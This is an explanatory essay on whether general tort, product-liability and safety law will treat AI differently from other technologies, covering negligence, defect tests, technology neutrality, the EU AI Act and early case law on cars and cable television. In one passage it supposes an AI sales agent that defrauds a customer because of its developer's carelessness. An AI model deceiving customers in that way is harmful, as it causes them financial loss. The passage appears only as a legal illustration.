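# Will general liability and product-safety law treat AI differently from other technologies?

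## The general rules and what it would mean to treat AI differently

Liability law determines who pays when one person or company harms another. Product-safety law determines what firms may sell and when they must recall it. Most of these rules are older than artificial intelligence (AI) and few of them name it, so judges, juries and agencies must work out how rules for motorists, doctors and manufacturers apply to software that drives, diagnoses and holds conversations. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, this is ordinary work for the courts because accountability for AI in cars, hospitals or homes raises no new kind of question. Even if that is right, the law could still treat AI differently from other technologies. A rule whose text names no technology is neutral on paper, but it is neutral in practice only if similar cases have similar outcomes whatever the technology.

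Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, governs most compensation for harm. In the United States it is largely state law, and judges made most of it case by case (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). Each rule therefore has some fifty versions. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), think states could diverge on the liability of AI developers, as they already have on the liability of gun manufacturers.

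### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to prove duty, breach, damage and causation.

Everyone has a general duty to avoid carelessly causing foreseeable physical harm, but what the duty requires varies. A motorist must drive with reasonable care, while a doctor must meet the standard that prevails in the medical community. Failing to meet the duty is called breach. One well-known way to assess breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a federal appeals court weighed the burden of a precaution (B) against the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under this approach, omitting the precaution is careless when B < P × L. Courts also consider industry custom, expert opinion and safety statutes.

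Damage usually means bodily injury or harm to property, and courts are much less willing to compensate people who have only lost money. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough to hold the defendant liable. In practice, the second requirement often means that the injury must have been foreseeable enough.

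The judge decides whether a duty exists and whether the evidence is strong enough to go to trial. In American cases a jury then typically decides breach and causation together, in a general verdict that gives no reasons. Ramakrishnan (2026) notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that this overlap gives judges some leeway, and that they often let thin evidence of causation go to the jury when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Because the jury gives no reasons, its verdict can also depend on how jurors feel about a machine without anyone having to record that. In England a judge without a jury decides nearly all such claims.

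Negligence is the fallback when no special rule fits. According to Ramakrishnan, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an industry-led body that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology. In July 2026, it similarly found "no conceptual reason" why negligence law could not cover AI failures, according to the law firm Wiggin's note *Liability for AI Harms*.

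### Strict product liability

Strict product liability makes a maker or commercial seller pay for harm caused by a defective product, without proof of carelessness. The claimant must show that the product was defective when the defendant sold it and that the defect caused the injury. American courts often take the wording of these rules from the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatements aren't binding until a court adopts them. The 1965 version made sellers liable even if they had taken "all possible care". The 1998 version, reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, sorts defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects.

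A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, such as a hairline crack that makes one soda bottle explode. A design defect is in the design itself, so every unit has it. A product has a warning defect when it lacks instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided more harm than it cost. According to *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024), most American courts now apply some form of risk-utility to design and a reasonableness test to warnings. Both are close to the test for negligence, so liability is strict for manufacturing defects but only loosely so for design and warnings.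 The main difference from negligence is that jurors examine the product more than the company's conduct.

The judge's instructions to the jury matter a lot. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a Texas jury found 11 to 1 that a manufacturing defect had caused a pickup truck to crash, and awarded the owner $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had defined a defect as a condition more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, and nobody had asked the jurors whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications.

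All of this applies only to products. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled, and courts have traditionally not applied strict liability to professional services such as medicine and engineering.

### Rules that agencies enforce

Product-safety law can apply before anyone is injured, while a tort claim requires an injury. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission sets safety standards for household goods and pursues recalls, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has similar powers over vehicles. The Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs and high-risk medical devices before they go on sale. Such federal law can displace state law, including tort claims, an effect lawyers call preemption. Depending on how Congress wrote the statute, an injured person may keep some state claims or lose them all.

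Consumer-protection law is more about honest dealing than physical danger. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, state attorneys general enforce state equivalents, and many states also let consumers sue. A false claim about what a product can do may break these laws even if the product never hurts anyone.

In both fields, an official first decides whom to pursue. If two firms sell equally faulty goods under the same law, the agency might contact only one of them.

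### Four meanings of "different treatment"

People who predict that the law will treat AI differently may have any of four things in mind.

A rule may name AI in its text. Ramakrishnan's examples include a 2025 California statute that stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, and the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill that would create a federal claim against AI developers modelled on product liability. Reading these technology-specific rules is enough to tell whether they single out AI.

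Judges may also build a doctrine that covers only AI. Ramakrishnan proposes that a person harmed by an AI model that has clearly malfunctioned should get to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Some states already have a malfunction doctrine in product liability. A court that extended it to negligence claims over AI models, but not over other malfunctioning things, would be making a technology-specific rule. American courts may soon have more guidance from the American Law Institute, which began a project on AI liability in 2024. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project concentrates on physical harm and starts from existing common law. The institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* was still in draft in June 2026.

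The doctrine can also stay the same while the facts differ. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises an example from the taskforce's statement on English law. The developer of a narrowly targeted AI application is likely to be liable when it causes harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model mostly is not, at least for uses that it could not foresee. Foreseeability is the test for both, and a scalpel maker's liability would differ from a steel mill's in much the same way. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project with Ramakrishnan, expects hard questions from the opacity of AI systems, their long supply chains and their growing autonomy, which are also facts that an ordinary rule can respond to.

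The remaining possibility is that the same doctrine, applied to similar facts, leads to a different result when AI is involved. Jurors might award higher or lower damages against a company because software made the mistake. An agency might investigate an AI toy and ignore an ordinary toy with the same fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) looks for this kind of effect in how mock jurors divide fault.

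Neutrality fails in practice only when a single rule gives different results on similar facts, because the technology has then changed the outcome without anyone having to justify it. An AI statute or an AI-only doctrine gives up neutrality openly, in the rule itself, where critics can attack it and legislators can repeal it. A neutral rule should also give different results when the facts differ. Negligence law, for example, should not demand the same precautions from a surgeon and a florist.

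It can be hard to tell whether a court is applying a rule unequally or responding to different facts. Suppose a patient loses a case because no expert can reconstruct why a piece of software misread a scan. The result could be neutral, because opacity is a real feature of the software. One test is to look for a non-AI case with the same feature, and Ramakrishnan supplies two. Courts routinely judge human error without working out how the person's brain produced it. They also relaxed the usual proof of causation for asbestos victims who could not otherwise have met it. A court that held AI claimants to a stricter standard than asbestos claimants in the same difficulty would be applying the rule unequally. Such comparisons are hard to make in practice, because no two cases match in every respect and judges disagree about which similarities matter.

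### Technology and domain

A second mistake is to confuse rules for AI with rules for the field in which someone uses it. Medicines and cars were under different liability rules long before either involved any AI. The 1998 products volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has special rules for prescription drugs and medical devices, and others for food. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits suits that penalise the content of speech, which protects publishers but is mostly irrelevant to carmakers.

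If a court compensates a patient whom an AI device misdiagnosed but rejects a claim from a user whom a chatbot misled, the difference may come from how the law already treats medical devices and publications, rather than from the use of AI. Road vehicles, medicine, consumer chatbots and online sales are each a domain, meaning a field of use with its own cases and regulators. Rules can differ between domains and still be neutral about technology within each one. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that liability should vary in this way, with negligence, product liability, other strict liability or special legislation governing different uses of AI. A legal system that took their advice would treat AI systems very differently from one another without necessarily being stricter or more lenient with AI than with other technologies.

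To isolate the effect of the technology, we have to compare an AI system with the non-AI product, or the person, that does the same job in the same domain. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, drivers are liable for negligence and car sellers for defects. A torts text on Open Casebook illustrates the difference with *Hammontree v. Jenner* (1971), in which Jenner had an epileptic seizure at the wheel and crashed into a bicycle shop. The California court applied negligence, and Jenner won. If driving software had failed and caused the same crash, the shopkeepers could have sued the manufacturer over a defect without showing that anyone had been careless.

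Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, objects that if machines carry heavier liability than the people they replace, tort law discourages the switch to machines even where they are safer. Abbott would therefore judge a machine's act by the negligence standard whenever the supplier can show that the machine is safer than a reasonable person. Abbott's later book extends the idea to a general default of equal treatment for people and AI.

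Compared with other products, though, the self-driving car gets no special treatment. The maker of a conventional car with defective brakes faces the same kind of claim. The usual reasons for strict liability also apply to driving software about as well as they do to brakes: the maker can test the product and spread the cost of accidents, and outsiders struggle to prove what went wrong at the factory. The law treated drivers and manufacturers differently before AI. Automation moves many accidents from the rules for drivers to the rules for manufacturers, which may be a good reason to change the law but is poor evidence that courts are treating AI unequally.

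A company can also face less liability for an AI system than for a person doing the same work. An employer generally pays for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Whittaker reports that in English law nobody can be liable in this way for the acts of an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. If the agent were human, its employer would ordinarily have to pay. With the AI agent, the customer has no remedy under existing American negligence doctrine, because the loss is purely financial.

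### One system in four settings

Suppose that an AI system makes one harmful error in every 100,000 uses, and that the same system runs in a car, a medical device, a consumer chatbot and a shop's customer-service bot.

| Setting | Typical harm | Law most likely to matter | Non-AI comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Injury to passengers or bystanders | Product liability, negligence, vehicle recalls | A car with a mechanical fault; a human driver |
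| Medical device | A missed or wrong diagnosis | Review before sale, product liability (subject to preemption), the doctor's professional duty | A device without AI; a clinician reading the same scan |
| Consumer chatbot | Self-harm, or illness after bad advice | Negligence, product liability if the court accepts that the chatbot is a product, consumer-protection law | A book, a search engine or a human adviser |
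| Shop's bot | Money lost through a false statement | Contract, misrepresentation, consumer-protection law | A shop assistant; a misprinted notice |

The four error rates are identical, but a single neutral formula would not require identical care. If a harmful error costs $2 million in the car and $50 at the shop, the expected loss per use under the *Carroll Towing* calculation is $20 in the car and a twentieth of a cent at the shop. A carmaker would therefore be careless to omit a safeguard that removed the error for one cent per use, but the shop could reasonably do without it.

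Treating AI differently could mean that the victim of a software steering error loses a case that the victim of an equally dangerous mechanical fault would have won. It could also mean that a shopper can't recover for a bot's false promise when the same words from a human shop assistant would have bound the shop. For a chatbot that gives information or advice, the right comparison is uncertain because nothing did quite the same job before. A book gives every reader the same text, a search engine mostly sends people elsewhere, and a counsellor owes a professional duty to the client. To judge whether a court has treated the chatbot neutrally, people first have to decide which of these it most resembles.

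## What technology neutrality means and who applies it

European telecommunications regulators faced a version of the chatbot problem in the 1990s, when telephone, cable television and mobile networks each had separate rules but the services that ran over them were starting to merge. Maxwell and Bourreau describe in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* how the European Union (EU) ended this separation in 2002. Under its Framework Directive, 2002/21/EC, national regulators were to make their rules technologically neutral wherever possible and apply one test of market power to every kind of network.

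The drafters tried to define things by what they do. The directive's definition of an electronic communications network, leaving aside its list of examples, covers any system that conveys signals by electromagnetic means, whatever information the signals carry. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) say in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), that this definition accommodated many technologies that appeared after 2002. In 2009 the EU made neutrality the norm for radio licences too. An operator licensed for second-generation mobile phones could in theory use the same frequencies for fourth-generation ones, but only with the regulator's permission. In the 1990s, by contrast, European authorities had imposed a single mobile standard, GSM, because they wanted one market for handsets.

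Electronic commerce raised the similar question of whether a sale or signature should have the same legal force on a screen as on paper. Legal scholar Paul Ohm, writing in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010), quotes three aims that Reed identified in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007): making laws that survive technical change, treating online and offline dealings equivalently, and encouraging the technology itself. The third aim seems at odds with neutrality.

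The phrase has since spread to EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act, and Almada calls it a popular slogan in *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*. In the United States, opponents of AI legislation use it. The American Enterprise Institute commentary *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) invokes neutrality to argue that neither the states nor Congress should regulate AI as such. *Law Proofing the Future* also defends this restraint.

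### Three senses that can conflict

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, examined technology neutrality as one of the slogans of information technology policy, and Reed asked whether it was as desirable as people assume. Both found that the term covers several ideas, three of which matter most for liability and safety law.

One meaning of technology neutrality is that law should regulate effects rather than the means of achieving them. Regulators call such a rule a performance standard, as opposed to a design standard, which prescribes the means. For a driverless car, a performance standard might limit how often the car fails to stop for a pedestrian, while a design standard might require a particular sensor. Maxwell and Bourreau think performance standards generally promote innovation, but they also note two drawbacks. Small firms have to guess which technology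 will satisfy the rule, and the regulator has to measure results instead of checking for a component. Performance standards may therefore be unsuitable where results are hard to verify and failure would be disastrous, as in a nuclear power plant.

Neutrality can also mean equal treatment in practice, so that technologies that do the same job are subject to the same obligations.

In the remaining sense, technology neutrality means that a rule should survive changes in technology without constant amendment. Koops considers the principle most relevant to how legislatures draft, but thinks legislation should avoid naming technologies only as far as people can still tell what the law requires of them. Electronic signatures, one of Koops's case studies, illustrate the trade-off. If a statute accepted only signatures made with a named encryption method, traders would know exactly what to buy, but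 the statute would become obsolete along with the method. If it accepted any reliable method, it could last for decades, but traders might have to wait for a lawsuit to learn whether a given method was reliable. Koops proposes combining abstract rules with concrete ones and reviewing them periodically.

Internet telephony shows how durability and equal treatment can conflict. Directive 2002/21/EC defined an electronic communications service as one that consists wholly or mainly in conveying signals. The definition named no technology, but it described what the network did rather than what callers cared about, which was the conversation. Traditional telephone companies met the definition. Skype let its users call each other over networks that other companies ran, and Meyers and colleagues recount that such services fell outside it. Telephone companies therefore had obligations that their internet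 rivals escaped, even where both offered callers the same thing, and they complained about this for years. Lawmakers could not treat the two kinds of call alike without changing the definition, and they eventually rewrote it in the European Electronic Communications Code.

A neutral test can also produce unequal burdens for defensible reasons. The 2002 framework applied one competition test to all networks, and Maxwell and Bourreau report that it left mobile operators largely free of retail regulation while the dominant fixed-line companies carried heavy duties. Regulators had concluded that mobile and fixed lines belonged to different markets because customers did not see them as substitutes. If they were right, the test was neutral and the unequal burdens reflected real differences between the markets.

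### When identical treatment gives unequal results

Craig (2016), in *Technological Neutrality*, argues that applying the same words to every technology can defeat the purpose of neutrality. Any rule strikes a balance between competing interests that depends partly on what existing technology can do, so when the technology changes, the same words produce a different balance. Craig calls indifference to this "technology blindness" and thinks neutral law has to adjust as technologies evolve to preserve the original balance. Craig calls this equilibrium adjustment, a term from Orin Kerr's work on the limits of police searches.

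Two Canadian Supreme Court decisions in copyright, Craig's field, show the disagreement. In *Canadian Broadcasting Corp. v. SODRAC* (2015), broadcasters had made digital copies of works in the course of broadcasts for which they already had licences. The majority held that these were copies under the plain words of the statute, and that differences between analogue and digital practice did not matter. In *SOCAN v. Bell Canada* (2012), the court had to judge whether a music service's free samples were fair to copyright owners. It refused to count the total number of samples streamed, because doing so would put digital services at a disadvantage. The court treated neutrality as important in both cases, but took it to mean the same treatment for the same technical act in *SODRAC* and a similar outcome for a similar service in *Bell*.

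Craig would go further than either decision and ask which result best serves the purposes of copyright. But judges would then have to agree on those purposes, and Craig concedes that each version of neutrality can serve particular interests.

Tort law has the same difficulty. A claimant in a negligence case must prove carelessness whether a ladder or a neural network caused the injury. An engineer can examine the ladder, but the evidence about the network may be in the developer's records, and may not explain the error even if the claimant obtains it. Applying the same rule to both leaves the burden of proof with the claimant. On Craig's reasoning, easing that burden might be the neutral course, so Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule could count as restoring a balance, even though it would cover only AI. Developers could reply that claimants have always lost some cases for lack of evidence,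 and that nobody deliberately chose the old balance.

Ohm makes a different argument against neutrality, using American surveillance law. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 treated wire and radio communications differently. The National Security Agency faced almost no procedural hurdles to monitoring a foreigner abroad when the messages travelled by satellite, but significant ones when they travelled by fibre-optic cable. Satellites carried almost all transoceanic calls in 1978, but three decades later most traffic had moved to cables. Officials said the law was accidentally protecting foreign terrorists. Congress responded with a temporary fix in 2007 and a lasting one in 2008, after which the same rules applied to every medium.

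Ohm argues that every benefit claimed for neutral statutes can also be seen as a fault. Consistency can mean ignoring differences that matter. A durable rule also covers future technologies that intrude on privacy in ways Congress never considered. When a narrow statute becomes obsolete, legislators have to debate the subject again, and Ohm values that as a democratic check. Ohm accepts neutrality in some cases but objects to treating it as a principle. Others still see obsolescence as the larger problem. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, argues that forty years of technical change have left gaps in the American statute on electronic communications privacy, and calls for technology-neutral rules.

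Ohm's argument applies only partly to liability law. When a surveillance power becomes obsolete, the government has less reach, which may protect citizens while Congress reconsiders the law. But an obsolete liability rule may leave an injured person with no claim. Courts also revisit negligence with every new case, so there is less need for a deadline to make them reconsider it.

Requiring equal treatment doesn't determine which standard should apply. In the surveillance episode, Congress could have treated satellite and cable alike under either of the two standards, and it kept the lower one. Similarly, liability law could treat human drivers and driving software alike by holding both to negligence, as Abbott prefers for safe machines, or by making both strictly liable.

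### The dispute over the EU's AI Act

The European Commission said in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act that its definition of AI aimed to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", even though the law was specifically about AI. The final Act, in force since August 2024, covers machine-based systems that infer how to produce outputs, whether they follow logical rules or learn from data. Its safety duties originally depended on what people used a system for.

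ChatGPT's release in late 2022 exposed a problem with that design, because a general-purpose model has no single use. Lawmakers added duties for the models themselves, with stricter duties for those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. France, Germany and Italy objected that this broke with technology neutrality. They said the Act was meant to regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such".

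In *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (2025), Ojanen used the AI Act to test whether neutrality makes law last. Ojanen analysed nine policy documents from EU institutions, industry and civil society that mention technology neutrality or future-proofing, including the final Act. For each document, Ojanen asked how the writers framed neutrality and what they used it to justify. Ojanen then assessed the Act on its definition of AI, its capacity to anticipate risks, and its enforcement.

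Neutral drafting made the Act more durable in some respects. The broad definition can cover new kinds of system, and the Commission can update parts of the Act without a full legislative process. But Ojanen thinks the provisions on general-purpose models, which depart from neutrality, also made the Act more durable, because without them it would have been badly out of date from the start. Ojanen concludes that what matters is whether a provision widens or narrows what the law can reach.

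The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Ojanen relies on policy documents, which are better evidence of what people meant by neutrality than of how long a statute will last, and this one had been in force for little more than a year. Ojanen's measure of durability mostly captures coverage, and a law with a chapter on general-purpose models will cover more of them than a law without one. Ojanen also accepts that the Act's actual resilience will depend on enforcement.

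Meyers and colleagues are more critical of the same provisions. They call the computing threshold a significant shift away from neutrality and expect it to become a poor proxy for risk. Developers can now train small models on the outputs of large ones, or specialise them for particular tasks, to get capabilities that once required far more computing power. The Commission can move the threshold, but a new one would still measure computing power rather than risk. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI services, were among the organisations that supported or advised the project, though Meyers and colleagues say the views are their own.

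Ojanen and the CERRE paper disagree less than they seem to, because a provision can extend a law to chatbots it would otherwise have missed and still set a boundary that soon makes no sense. In November 2025, fifteen months after the AI Act took effect, the Commission proposed amendments to it, including delays to some duties and simpler compliance for smaller firms. *LLMs Meet the AI Act* identifies revising the law too often as the main danger in legislating this way.

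The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued in 2023 that the draft Act was not neutral because it covered many AI systems that pose no new risks. It wanted the law to focus on machine-learning systems that people cannot interpret. Ojanen replies that this would require lawmakers to treat some kinds of AI differently from others, so the Center is asking for technology-specific law.

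Whether the Act is neutral depends on what AI is compared with, and the two sides use different comparisons. The Center has a point that the Act gives an AI system special treatment compared with ordinary software that does the same job. Ojanen is right that a broad definition treats different AI techniques more neutrally.

Part of the difficulty is regulating a general-purpose model before anyone knows how it will be used. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that systems for hiring, lending and tenant screening all make decisions about people and raise similar fairness concerns. But the same language model may write a children's story, a legal brief or computer code, and each can go wrong in its own way. These uses share little beyond technical properties such as the model's size, which are a poor guide to the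 harm. Wang and colleagues would therefore regulate uses and impacts.

They also cite New Mexico's HB 60, a bill that defines AI broadly but includes a requirement suited to older technology. Its definition covers systems that generate content, and it requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement makes sense for a credit-scoring program with a known list of inputs, but a language model that learned from a vast body of text has no such list.

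Tort law avoids the threshold problem because a claim concerns a particular use that hurt a particular person. The drawback is that someone has to decide, usually after the injury, what difference the technology makes.

### Who makes the decision

Almada (2024), in *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence*, argues that technology-neutral regulation delegates the power to determine what the law says about a technology. The legislature writes a rule without mentioning technical details, so when a new technology arrives, somebody else has to decide whether and how those details matter. Almada therefore thinks scholars should spend less time checking whether a statute mentions a technology and more time studying who holds the delegated power and what limits it.

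Almada's account of EU legislation also fits tort law, which leaves a great deal open. The phrase "reasonable care" does not specify whether a developer must retest a system after each update, or whether to compare the system's performance with a person's or another program's. A court has to answer such questions when somebody sues over an update that went wrong.

| Who decides | A question that neutral wording leaves open | What limits the answer |
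|---|---|---|
| Judge | Does this developer owe this user a duty of care? | Precedent, written reasons, appeal |
| Jury | Was the testing reasonable? | The judge's instructions; earlier verdicts don't bind jurors |
| Safety agency | Is this software fault serious enough to pursue a recall? | Its statute, its budget, review by courts |
| Standards body | What level of accuracy is adequate? | Its own procedures, with limited public oversight |
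| Company | Which precautions will satisfy the rule for now? | The prospect of a lawsuit or an investigation |

Standards bodies are influential despite their low profile. Under the AI Act, the European organisations CEN and CENELEC turn general requirements, such as human oversight and robustness, into technical standards that companies can use to show compliance. Ojanen worries that industry dominates this process and that political choices about acceptable risk can be mistaken for technical ones. Companies also make many of the decisions themselves. Meyers and colleagues, citing the 2021 article "Structuring Techlaw" by Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard, say that neutral regulation often delegates more responsibility to the firms it covers.

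Neutral wording gives agencies flexibility. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can apply its ban on unfair or deceptive practices to a new business model without asking Congress for new authority. Maxwell and Bourreau welcome this flexibility but warn that it may tempt regulators to intervene in new markets before there is evidence of a lasting problem. An agency can also use its discretion not to act.

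When so many people can decide, their answers are likely to diverge even though no legislator wanted them to. Suppose the supreme courts of ten US states each face the same open question about AI developers, and each is 80% likely to answer yes. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten answer yes is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The states are therefore much more likely to split than to agree, even though every court leans the same way.

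Courts read one another's opinions, so they are more likely to agree than this calculation suggests. This also gives the earliest cases a large influence. If the first claimant has a weak case or a poor lawyer, judges elsewhere may follow a ruling that would otherwise have gone the other way. The early cases in each domain also start from different comparisons. A judge in a car case can draw on a long line of decisions about mechanical faults, while a judge in a chatbot case may turn to decisions about publishers. After a few years, courts could settle the same question about the same kind of software differently in the two domains.

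Juries are harder to keep consistent than judges. An appeal court can correct a judge's mistake about the law for a whole state, but it usually has to uphold a jury's finding about what was reasonable if the evidence could support it. Two juries could therefore hear the same evidence about the same software and disagree about whether the developer was careless, and both verdicts could stand.

Such divergence need not put AI at a disadvantage. If some decision-makers are too harsh on AI and others too lenient, results will vary from case to case, but the average will be about the same as for any other product. A consistent bias needs a common cause, such as a widespread belief among jurors that machines should never make mistakes. But variation matters to the people involved even when it averages out. An AI developer's lawyers have far fewer past decisions to consult than a brake manufacturer's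 lawyers do, so their client's results will be harder to predict even if every judge and juror tries to treat its software exactly like a brake.

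## How general rules treated earlier technologies

Brake manufacturers' lawyers can consult many past decisions because courts have applied general rules to cars for more than a century. Railways, aircraft and cable television started with few decisions of their own, so their history helps to show whether neutral rules treat technologies differently in practice, and whether that difference later disappears.

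### One statute, two readings

The US Copyright Act of 1976 is a useful test because Congress meant it to cover machines nobody had yet invented. It gives copyright owners the exclusive right to perform their works publicly, which includes transmitting them to the public "by means of any device or process".

Aereo sold broadcast television over the internet without a licence from the copyright owners. As Justice Breyer explained in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014), the company kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber picked a programme, a server assigned one antenna to that person alone, tuned it to the broadcast and saved a separate copy in that person's folder. A few seconds later, it began streaming the copy only to that subscriber. This design let Aereo argue that none of its transmissions went to the public, because each went to one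 person.

A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Breyer, writing for the majority, focused on what a subscriber or broadcaster would notice, and found an "overwhelming likeness to the cable companies" that Congress had brought under the Act in 1976. If separate antennas were enough to escape the law, cable companies could install them too and stop paying. Justice Scalia, dissenting, focused on who chose the programme. Aereo's equipment did nothing until a subscriber clicked, so he compared the company to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. WILMAP's *American Broadcasting Cos., Inc. v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014), an entry in a Stanford database, quotes his complaint about an improvised "looks-like-cable-TV" standard. The majority declined to say how the Act would apply to cloud services, as the law firm Weil (2014) noted, so companies with other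 unfamiliar designs still could not be sure how the Act applied to them.

Both readings can be called neutral. Before the US Supreme Court ruled, Sag pointed out in *Aereo, Copyright, Technological neutrality, function v. effect* that Aereo had the same effect as a cable service but functioned like a remote video recorder. Sag preferred to judge by function, because the Copyright Act gives copyright owners rights over particular acts, and owners could still object to Aereo's thousands of copies. Canada's Supreme Court had divided over much the same choice in copyright cases.

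Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, concludes that technology-neutral drafting defeats its own aims. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, summarizes the argument before replying to it. The argument is that legislators cannot predict the cost of applying an old right to a new machine. General wording also leaves many cases in doubt, and more arise as unforeseen machines appear, while Congress assumes that a neutral law needs no updating. In those cases, the result depends on whether the judge looks at the machine's structure or its output. A law that automatically extends old rights to new businesses also tends to protect established businesses.

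Greenberg's examples include the file-sharing services Napster, Aimster and Grokster. All three let people download music without paying, but courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the systems were designed differently. Greenberg would rewrite the Act around listed categories of technology and have an agency decide where each new device belongs. Most devices that fit no category could operate for a fee.

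Linford accepts much of the criticism of technology-neutral rules but doubts that more specific rules would solve the problem. If a park bans skateboards instead of vehicles, someone still has to decide whether a Segway is a skateboard, and can still compare either how the two are built or what they do. In the abstract, Linford blames some of the errors on "lack of judicial fidelity" to neutrality and others on ordinary common-law reasoning by analogy.

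Infidelity may explain the file-sharing cases, but it does not explain *Aereo* well. The Act did not specify whether judges should compare structure or output, so Breyer and Scalia could both claim to be following it. Litigants used the ambiguity to their advantage. A Duke University Libraries blog post observed that publishers had relied on neutrality when they sued Georgia State University over electronic course readings. When neutrality seemed to favour Aereo, an advocate for rights holders argued that the law should presume new technologies illegal until legislators had examined them.

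### What the first cases leave behind

Tort judges often have no statute to interpret, so they depend more on earlier cases. *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles* (Graham 2012) examines how tort law first handled technologies such as cars, aircraft, radio and television, and Tasers, and identifies five recurring patterns. One is that the first lawsuits over an invention may differ from later ones, yet the rules they produce are surprisingly persistent.

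Several early car cases were about horses. The plaintiff in *Indiana Springs Co. v. Brown* (1905) was travelling to Attica by buggy in May 1902 when the gentle horse pulling it encountered an automobile for the first time. According to the complaint, the car was red, very noisy, eight and a half feet high and the first in the community. The Indiana court held that a machine's tendency to frighten horses was no reason to prohibit it, and that what mattered was "the adaptation and use, rather than the form or kind of conveyance".

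Some courts were less welcoming to cars. In *Nason v. West* (1900), a New York court objected to machines "puffing and snorting through the streets", even though the defendant had driven carefully. The legal research company Alexi reproduces the passage from a 1952 California opinion about the period. By 1905, in *Murphy v. Wait*, New York judges were asking only whether the driver used reasonable care once the horse took fright. A Kansas statute required motorists to slow down for frightened horses and stop if the rider signalled, but in *McDonald v. Yoder* (1909) the court said that this largely repeated the common law. In 1937 the California Supreme Court held that a truck driver did not have to stop just because a horse and rider were approaching. The strange early cases did little lasting damage because most of these courts applied a general standard of care, which still worked after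 horses had left the roads.

Copyright law handled cable television less well at first. Breyer recounts two earlier Supreme Court cases. In *Fortnightly* (1968), a company had put antennas on hills and run cables to homes in two cities. The equipment did much the same job as a household aerial, so the Court classed the company with viewers, who do not "perform" a programme by watching it. By *Teleprompter* (1974), a cable company was carrying signals from hundreds of miles away. The Court recognised that viewers might not be able to afford equipment that could do this, but kept the classification. Congress had to change the statute to end it.

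These were copyright cases, but they illustrate another of Graham's patterns, that analogies based on similarities in form become less suitable over time. A mast on a hill looked like a large aerial, and the comparison remained in use after the business had changed too much for it to fit. The choice of comparison is now open for automated cars. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* lists elevators, aircraft autopilots and human beings among the candidates, but argues for horses because they, like automated cars, perceive and interpret the world around them. A court that accepted this comparison could apply a long line of precedents, but none would address a manufacturer's ability to change a car's behaviour overnight.

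Graham also found that courts may struggle to separate an invention's unreasonable risks from its benefits. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had no seats, seat belts or brakes, and Ausness, in *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!*, calls it a "flying deathtrap". But a claimant who challenged its design would have had to show that a safer aeroplane was feasible in 1903. Otherwise the claim would have been against flying itself. According to *Torts v Technology* (2016), American product liability law avoids that argument by refusing claims that an entire category of product is defective. Courts can still have trouble weighing a technology's risks against its benefits later. Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) discusses J. Storrs Hall's theory that lawsuits caused the collapse of private aviation in the United States. If Hall is right, juries compensated individual crash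 victims without having to consider the value of the whole industry.

Early users may find it especially hard to recover damages. Stein (2022) explains that the defence of assumption of risk can defeat a claim completely when the injured person knowingly and voluntarily took the risk. First adopters of AI often volunteer eagerly but know little about its dangers, so they would recover nothing if a court emphasised their enthusiasm over their ignorance. Bystanders are less vulnerable to this defence. A commentary in Slate noted that a driver who died while using Tesla's Autopilot had arguably accepted the risk, while a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car had not.

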